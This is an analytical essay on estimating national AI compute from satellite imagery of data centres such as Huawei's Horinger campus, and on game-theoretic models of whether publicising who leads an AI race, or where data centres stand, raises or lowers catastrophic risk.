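Satellite images are best at showing construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The builder may have meant something else by "steel structures".

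Once a data centre is running, little changes on the outside. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data centre holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show chips, but thinks the images support broad estimates of capacity.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

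Researchers can estimate the compute of a single data-centre campus from outside. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's compute for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published in November 2026.

Cottier and Bye first worked out which buildings were likely to hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and almost all of it turns into heat. They therefore left out the buildings in the north zone, which had few cooling towers. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment.

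They then estimated power from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = (cooling capacity of one unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers themselves use. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google site in Nebraska, its model estimated the total capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied.

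The cooling at the four Horinger buildings could support an estimated 286 MW if the buildings were full, but they probably aren't. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the reported occupancy rate for racks in the surrounding district, about 76 per cent, which reduces the total to 216 MW. If this campus were completely full, the true figure would be about a third higher.

Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured ghost images around the fans, which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. A local government notice implied that the fourth building was finished in September but not yet in use. The three running buildings used an estimated 170 MW.

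To estimate the number of chips from the buildings' power, the researchers needed to know which chips Huawei had installed, which photographs could not show. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They therefore assigned the first building a mixture of the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the others only the 910C. This gave about 105,000 of the newer chips and 8,000 of the older ones, which works out to roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for other equipment.

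Analysts usually compare different chips by converting them into equivalent numbers of H100s, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs about 76 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, so 105,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s. Including the older chips, the estimate for Horinger was 81,000, and Cottier and Bye were 90 per cent confident that the true figure lay between 36,000 and 141,000.

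### How the 7 per cent figure holds up

The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 7 per cent as much compute, or between 3 and 13 per cent using the ends of the Horinger range. Cottier and Bye also write that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, which is likely but not certain on their own figures.

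The figure for Colossus 2 is also uncertain, although outsiders had better evidence for it. SpaceX reported the numbers of processors and megawatts in an investor filing, and Epoch AI checked them against satellite and drone images. But about half of the total comes from an expansion that the filing described as the next phase. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling and power equipment that SpaceX had completed the expansion by June 2026. If that conclusion were wrong and none of the expansion's chips were running, Horinger would have about 15 per cent of Colossus 2's compute.

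The cooling model is also somewhat less well tested than it looks. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions with another figure, they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But it had adjusted the model using the same comparison data, so the predictions might be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts (GW) because it had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. The researchers noticed because no building of that size could use so much power, but they might have missed a smaller mistake.

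None of this is likely to reverse the finding that Colossus 2 is much bigger, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what an analyst measures. Horinger uses about 18 per cent as much IT power as Colossus 2, a gap of less than six to one. The compute gap is about fourteen to one because SpaceX's Nvidia chips do roughly two and a half times as much work per megawatt. An analyst who could count cooling units but knew nothing about the chips would greatly overestimate Horinger's compute.

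Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Horinger has one more building under construction. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 could reach 1.8 million a year earlier.

### Counting a whole country

One campus can't show how much compute China has. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used only about 11 per cent of them.

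SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, tried to measure data-centre capacity across all of China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the firm tracked more than 1,000 data centres run by over 60 operators and found more than 24 GW of capacity. The firm expects the United States to have 56 GW by the end of 2026.

According to Everlyn and colleagues, earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. A range that wide could support almost any view of the rivalry. If the lowest estimate were 5 GW, the highest would be 75 GW, well above the American total. They attribute the differences to a lack of accessible records. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's capacity but is private and files no public accounts in the United States. Several of the largest landlords have never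 listed their shares either, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Some estimates may also have counted different things.

A building-by-building count improves on that, but the SemiAnalysis figure has two drawbacks as evidence about AI. First, the firm sells its full data to clients, so outsiders can't check the total as easily as they can check Epoch AI's published calculations. Second, the 24 GW covers data centres of every kind, including old ones built for websites and storage. Many have empty space, even though China is short of capacity suited to AI. By this measure China has more than 40 per cent of the American total, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei produces will provide only about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia's.

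Counting buildings in China also misses the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October the *South China Morning Post* put this at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That would be about 12 times the compute at Horinger. The true figure may be far from this, because cloud companies don't publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, could only place it between 670,000 and 9 million. Epoch AI has probably photographed some of the American-owned data centres that hold this compute, but photographs don't show that Chinese companies are renting it.

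### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

Even a perfect count of the computers would not show what they are used for. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied this problem in weapons technology generally. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and they argue that two variables determine how hard a technology is to control by agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe applied two variables to 24 weapons technologies. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a state develops it, where the state puts it and how quickly civilian equipment could switch to military work. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors who check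 one use also learn about others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Easiest to limit: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits possible with little or no inspection: warships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Limits possible with close inspection: nuclear plants | A "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail: cyber weapons, drones |

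The military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to distinguish over time. In 1962 American intelligence could find the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles. By 1971 space rockets had become larger and missiles had moved into silos, so analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe say better satellites had little to do with this change. Their explanation for the success of SALT I therefore differs from the one Vaynman gave with Coe, which relied on better surveillance.

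Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Signs of military use would be hidden in software, and states would refuse to let inspectors examine it because similar systems would run throughout their armed forces and economies. This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does.

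Their theory concerns agreements, but the same variables help explain what unilateral exposure can achieve. When military and civilian uses look alike, a photograph of a site proves little about what it is used for. Horinger's cooling towers would look the same whether its customers were designing medicines or missiles. High integration makes leaks more damaging, because a large data centre's customer list could expose banks, hospitals and ministries along with any weapons laboratory.

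The largest data centres may be easier to observe than AI as a whole. They are few and hard to confuse with warehouses, so outsiders can usually find them. They resemble nuclear plants in this respect. A senior American official said in 1967 that a nuclear plant's location was often easy to discover, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Algorithms are even harder to observe because they need no building of their own.

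### Which fears this evidence can settle

Exposure works best against exaggerated claims about size. In August 2026 Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the Envision Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia had begun operating. Envision said the campus could support a million AI chips and called it the most productive AI data centre in the world. SemiAnalysis visited the following month and found that Envision had built the first 120 MW of a planned 800 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. At Horinger's power use per chip, 120 MW would run about 80,000 chips. An American official who believed Envision's claims would have thought China had a site comparable to Colossus 2.

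The same methods should reveal a very large new site well before it opens, since the Horinger buildings took about two years to go from first shell to full operation. The warning may be shorter elsewhere, because Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data centre in under a year. Smaller sites are easier to miss. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, and most of the sites in it were American.

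Evidence about who has more compute is less likely to calm both sides. An American who fears losing the lead may find the Horinger study reassuring. A Chinese official presumably already knew how few chips Huawei could supply, and would learn from the study that the Americans know too. The gap also gives the United States a reason to keep its export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping them because exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that China needs to speed up its own chip production.

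The same evidence can also alarm Americans. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a boom in Chinese electricity supply that could help narrow the gap. Power stations are as visible as data centres, and China looks strong on electricity supply. Whether a comparison reassures a government therefore depends partly on which resource it expects to run short.

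Compute is also a poor guide to how good a country's models are. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, China as ahead in energy, and the two sides as level in AI models. If this is right, Chinese companies have made up for much of their shortage of chips, perhaps with rented compute or more efficient methods, and observers can't tell which by looking at data centres from outside.

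The chips may also be less useful than their specifications suggest. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns is an incomplete measure. A Huawei-led team has reported using 910C chips for post-training, the stage that refines a model's behaviour, on DeepSeek models with 1.6 trillion parameters. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* points out that this doesn't prove the chips can handle pre-training, the much larger job of building a leading model from scratch. Earlier reports said that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents might therefore be less useful for pre-training than 81,000 real H100s.

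The fear of a sudden advance in algorithms is the hardest to settle. Suppose a rival's strength in AI is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If outsiders know the compute only to within a factor of 15, and the efficiency to within a factor of 5 (a figure invented for illustration), the strongest programme that fits the evidence is 75 times as strong as the weakest. A study that narrowed the compute to a factor of 4, about the width of the Horinger range, would reduce the 75 to 20. Even an exact count of the chips would leave a factor of 5, so a government that assumes the worst would still plan for a rival five times as strong as the weakest one possible.

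Outsiders would also struggle to notice a powerful model that its developer kept secret. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (December 2025) that Microsoft's largest site could do 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The original training took 90 to 100 days. Microsoft's site could repeat it in little more than one day, and the building would look the same as on any other day. As data centres grow, a training run of any given size becomes easier to hide among ordinary work. This is also a problem for proposals to deter a rush to build powerful AI, because a rival has to notice a project before it can respond.

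Leaks can reveal details of an AI programme that photographs can't. In 2026, a transcript was published of remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, about the company's computing resources, its training methods and the quality of Huawei's systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checked several of the technical claims against company disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. Such checks can show whether a claim is physically plausible. They work less well when the claim is that a company has found a better algorithm, because the obvious test is to run the algorithm, and a leak detailed enough to allow that would also let every rival use it.

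## Whether knowing who leads makes an AI race more dangerous

Publishing which country leads in AI might do harm even if outsiders could measure the programmes well enough to know. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may skip safety tests to stay in front. If careless work on a very powerful AI can cause a disaster for everyone, skipping those tests puts both countries in more danger, even though neither has threatened the other.

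### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

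A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9, for example, scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7 and then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

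When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level (the chance that its AI works) equals its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3, because the leader's AI works 60 per cent of the time and the follower values that success at half its own, so the follower has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by losing.

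At enmity 1 the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will undercut the leader on safety whenever that gives it any chance of winning. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3. With the same lead, the risk of disaster is 40 per cent between mild rivals and 70 per cent between bitter ones.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

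| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Not knowing who leads makes teams careful because they can't tell whether cutting safety will help them win. When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, a team that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds 10 percentage points of risk without any benefit.

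Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. In the same case, a team with capability 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2 because it expects to lose. This danger is limited because a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

With full information, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. If a team with capability 1.6 learns that its rival has 1.3, it cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.3. If it learns that its rival has only 0.4, it raises its safety to 1. The added risk in close races outweighs the gain in safety elsewhere, so the average risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent.

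Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and in every row of the table the risk is higher with information than under total ignorance. But developers usually know about their own work already, so publication is more likely to move them from knowing their own capability to knowing everyone's. That change raises the risk in two rows, leaves it the same in one and lowers it by 14 points in the other. In the 2013 paper, Armstrong and colleagues reply that developers may know their resources without knowing how hard AI is to build, and so not know their real capability, but this argument is less persuasive now than it was then.

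Publicity could also bring new teams into the race. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and full information, a third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 per cent.

### How decisive the race is

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and they measure this with a number, *m*:

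chance that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the lead is state 1's score minus state 2's. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.3 gives state 1 a 57 per cent chance when *m* is 1, 86 per cent when it is 6, and more than 99 per cent when it is 20.

Disclosure then makes states more careful if it shows they are far apart, because the leader feels safe and the follower has little to gain by taking risks, but it leads them to cut corners on safety if it shows they are close. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how decisive the race is. If two states are tied and one gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when *m* is 2, which is hardly worth the danger, but to 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

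Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer when *m* rises above about 6. Even then, public knowledge may not add much risk. With the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not capabilities are public.

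It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will work, and more decisive once that becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast when they would finish.

A race to train larger versions of a design that already works looks decisive, because more compute reliably gives better results. A race that depends on unexpected ideas would be less decisive. In 2023 the three researchers warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has advanced much faster since then, which weakens their case for public knowledge.

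They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The race to build ICBMs: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race: high risk | States that accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race fits the model best. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until Sputnik showed how far the Soviets had got, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The other cases fit less well. The model is about how carefully states develop a technology, but the American missile build-up was mainly about having more missiles, and South Africa had no obvious rival racing it to a bomb.

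Neither model allows for false beliefs, though they have mattered a great deal in real races. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Suppose, at enmity 1, that a leader is 0.6 ahead but thinks its lead is 0.1. It will choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a 90 per cent risk of disaster. An analyst who corrected the mistake would cut the risk to 40 per cent. The missile gap was a similar mistake, but it affected missile numbers rather than safety. Correcting such mistakes is the best reason to publish an accurate estimate of who leads.

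### An experiment on falling behind

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment for which the researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others failed a comprehension test or ran out of time.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The winner got a prize worth £2 but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum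 of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In the comparison the researchers had planned, the 60 and 90 per cent groups both chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, did so 64 per cent of the time. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one of the two fullest statistical models. In the other, the increase was about a quarter and not statistically significant. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

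The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of doing the same, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The association was statistically significant in all four of the main models that included it, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that such results don't isolate cause and effect.

The experiment didn't test whether disclosure is dangerous, because every player could always see the rival's choices and progress. A test would have to hide this information from some pairs. The players' situation was also very different from that of states. They were individuals with two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment does suggest that a rival's carelessness may matter more than its position in the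 race. Neither race model captures this, because the teams in them respond to known capabilities rather than to what they have just seen a rival do.

### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

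The match probably added urgency to Chinese AI efforts that were already under way. The head of the Chinese search company Baidu had proposed a national AI project in 2015, and the government issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match. Still, China did not relax when it learned that it was behind. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues holds capability fixed and covers only safety, so China's response doesn't refute it. But the model leaves out that a state that finds itself behind can spend years building up its capability. The 2017 plan also called for AI laws, ethical standards and safety assessments, so it isn't evidence that China cut corners.

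The American reaction to DeepSeek was faster. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best on several tests, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Some apparent responses to R1 came too early to have been caused by it. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January, within hours of taking office. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. After the market fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company would bring some releases forward. It released its next model on 31 January, but he had already promised that model for around that date.

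A clearer response was an attempt to hold China back. The leaders of a House committee on China urged the government to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The government did so in April and said in July that it would allow sales again. The race models leave out this option, since a leader in them can only choose its own safety level. Trying to slow a rival might widen the leader's lead and let it be more careful, but it also gives the rival a reason to distrust the leader.

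### Announcements and exposures

DeepMind and DeepSeek wanted the world to know about AlphaGo and R1, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik, so neither system is a case of unilateral exposure.

| Capability | Who made it public | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | The Soviet government | The Soviets were ahead |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | DeepMind | China was behind |
| R1, 2025 | DeepSeek | China was close |
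| DeepSeek's stock of chips, 2025 | SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek had needed more hardware than many thought |
| Huawei's Horinger campus, 2026 | Epoch AI | China was far behind in compute |

Developers usually choose to announce something impressive, while outside analysts also find weaknesses. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, but many people took this for the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI. At the end of January, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, which made it look more like a well-equipped competitor than a company with an extraordinary algorithm.

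If announcements tend to make rivals look strong and exposures more often reveal their limits, then announcements are more dangerous in a race model. The strongest reactions did follow announcements, but five cases are too few to settle the question, and the Horinger estimate is only weeks old. An exposure that reveals strength can also provoke a response, as the discovery of China's silos did.

### How close the race is now

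Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ partly because they measure different things. In June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 per cent.

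Other estimates are in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best public models from closed developers. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) said the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

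A small gap in test scores can mean a large difference in error rates. If one model gets 95 per cent of a test right and another scores 6 per cent lower, the weaker one makes more than twice as many mistakes. These comparisons also leave out any better models that developers are keeping private.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a government considering a slowdown also needs to know how much its rival relies on its technology. The paper separates what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. Suppose China is three months behind and half its speed comes from American models. If the United States paused, China would have nothing new to copy and would need six months to catch up instead of three. An American who saw only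 the three-month figure would think a pause was twice as risky as it really was.

The gap between the United States and China may also matter less than Americans suppose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right about China, frequent headlines about a shrinking gap could push the United States to cut corners to beat a rival that isn't racing to superintelligence.

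So far, people have kept talking about safety even in a close race. In September ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments had expressed concern about AI's risks as China closed the gap. The same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. But the safety accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September does not limit the speed of development.

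### Races without a finish line

Both race models end when somebody wins, but real AI development has had no such moment. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, DeepSeek matched much of its performance four months later, and both went on to build better ones. The models' single finish line may still be realistic if some future system gives its owner a lasting advantage, but while a race continues, rivals have time to watch and respond to each other.

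That can reverse the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a slower, fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can hold back as long as its rival does, and threaten to race if the rival breaks away.

The threat to race in response works only if a firm finds out in time that its rival is racing. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed and new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. If the danger is low, both firms race regardless of what they can see, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even when models stay hidden for a long time. Between those levels, restraint lasts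 only if hidden models are discovered quickly, so an outsider who revealed them sooner would make restraint easier.

Faster detection isn't always better, though. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival never will. Better monitoring generally helps them stop. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait until it has seen the other stop, so a small improvement in monitoring may do harm even where a larger one would help.

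Publishing how a rival's AI works, unlike publishing how good it is, might remove the rival's lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that finish the last stage of development in 18 months when they race and would take 69 under a common rule. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But one leaked algorithm is far from the constant, universal publication that this result needs, and it would also help developers who had not been in the race.

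### When nobody knows what safety costs

The race models also assume that every team knows how safety affects its score and the risk of disaster. A team that gives up 0.1 of safety gains 0.1 in its score and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster if it wins. No real developer knows either number. Some safety work doesn't set a developer back in the race. Training AI models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved and more useful. Other work, such as months of testing before a release, takes time, but nobody can say how much risk it removes.

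A developer that overestimates how much safety work sets it back will cut too much of that work when it hears that a rival is close. Better knowledge of the danger would not always help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race to build human-level AI even when they expect success to leave them worse off. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, shows that making a risky technology safer can lead states to use it more freely, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

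Developers may also decide how strict their safeguards should be by looking at their rivals'. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It attached conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under a policy like that, evidence that a rival is careless could lead a developer to lower its standards even if the rival is far behind, and evidence that the rival's safeguards are better than feared would remove a reason to lower them.

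## Whether known data-centre sites invite attack or support deterrence

In the race models, a state that falls behind can work faster or cut corners, but it can't sabotage its rival's project, as a real state could. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on the possibility of sabotage. If they are right, a rivalry is safer when each side knows where the other's largest AI data centres are and could disable them.

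### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could use the system to invent unmatched weapons, perhaps including defences that make other countries' nuclear missiles useless. They argue that because the first state's survival is at risk either way, it will sabotage the project instead of waiting, and that a state expecting sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

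"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first.

A state would begin by spying on the developer, then try covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Beyond that, it could threaten assets unrelated to AI.

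Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) believe it already describes the position of the United States and China, because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years, so a buried equivalent might take six to ten years, and a rival could sabotage the site at any point before it opened.

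### Why exposure counts as a stabiliser

The theory works best if data centres are visible. A state can't credibly threaten a project it doesn't know about, and without good information it might attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots for consumers. They expect spying to supply some of this information and the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site's code and report only whether the site kept to agreed limits. That would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because foreign inspectors would learn nothing else about the site.

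Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that data centres must stay vulnerable. They want an understanding that nobody will fortify them, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. They warn that even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was coming. They also want large data centres built far from cities, as missile silos were, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

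Data centres are like missile silos in their geography but not in their role in deterrence. Under MAD, weapons had to survive while cities lay exposed, which is why a photograph of a missile truck can undermine deterrence. A data centre is more like a city, because it is what its owner fears losing. The hackers, spies and missiles the owner would use to retaliate are elsewhere. On this theory, publishing a data centre's location can support deterrence, because it makes the rival's threat of sabotage more believable without weakening the owner's threat to retaliate in kind.

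Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Epoch AI's study of Horinger provided some of the same transparency without anyone's permission, but it could not show whether Huawei's customers were doing anything a rival should fear.

### Signs that are hard to read

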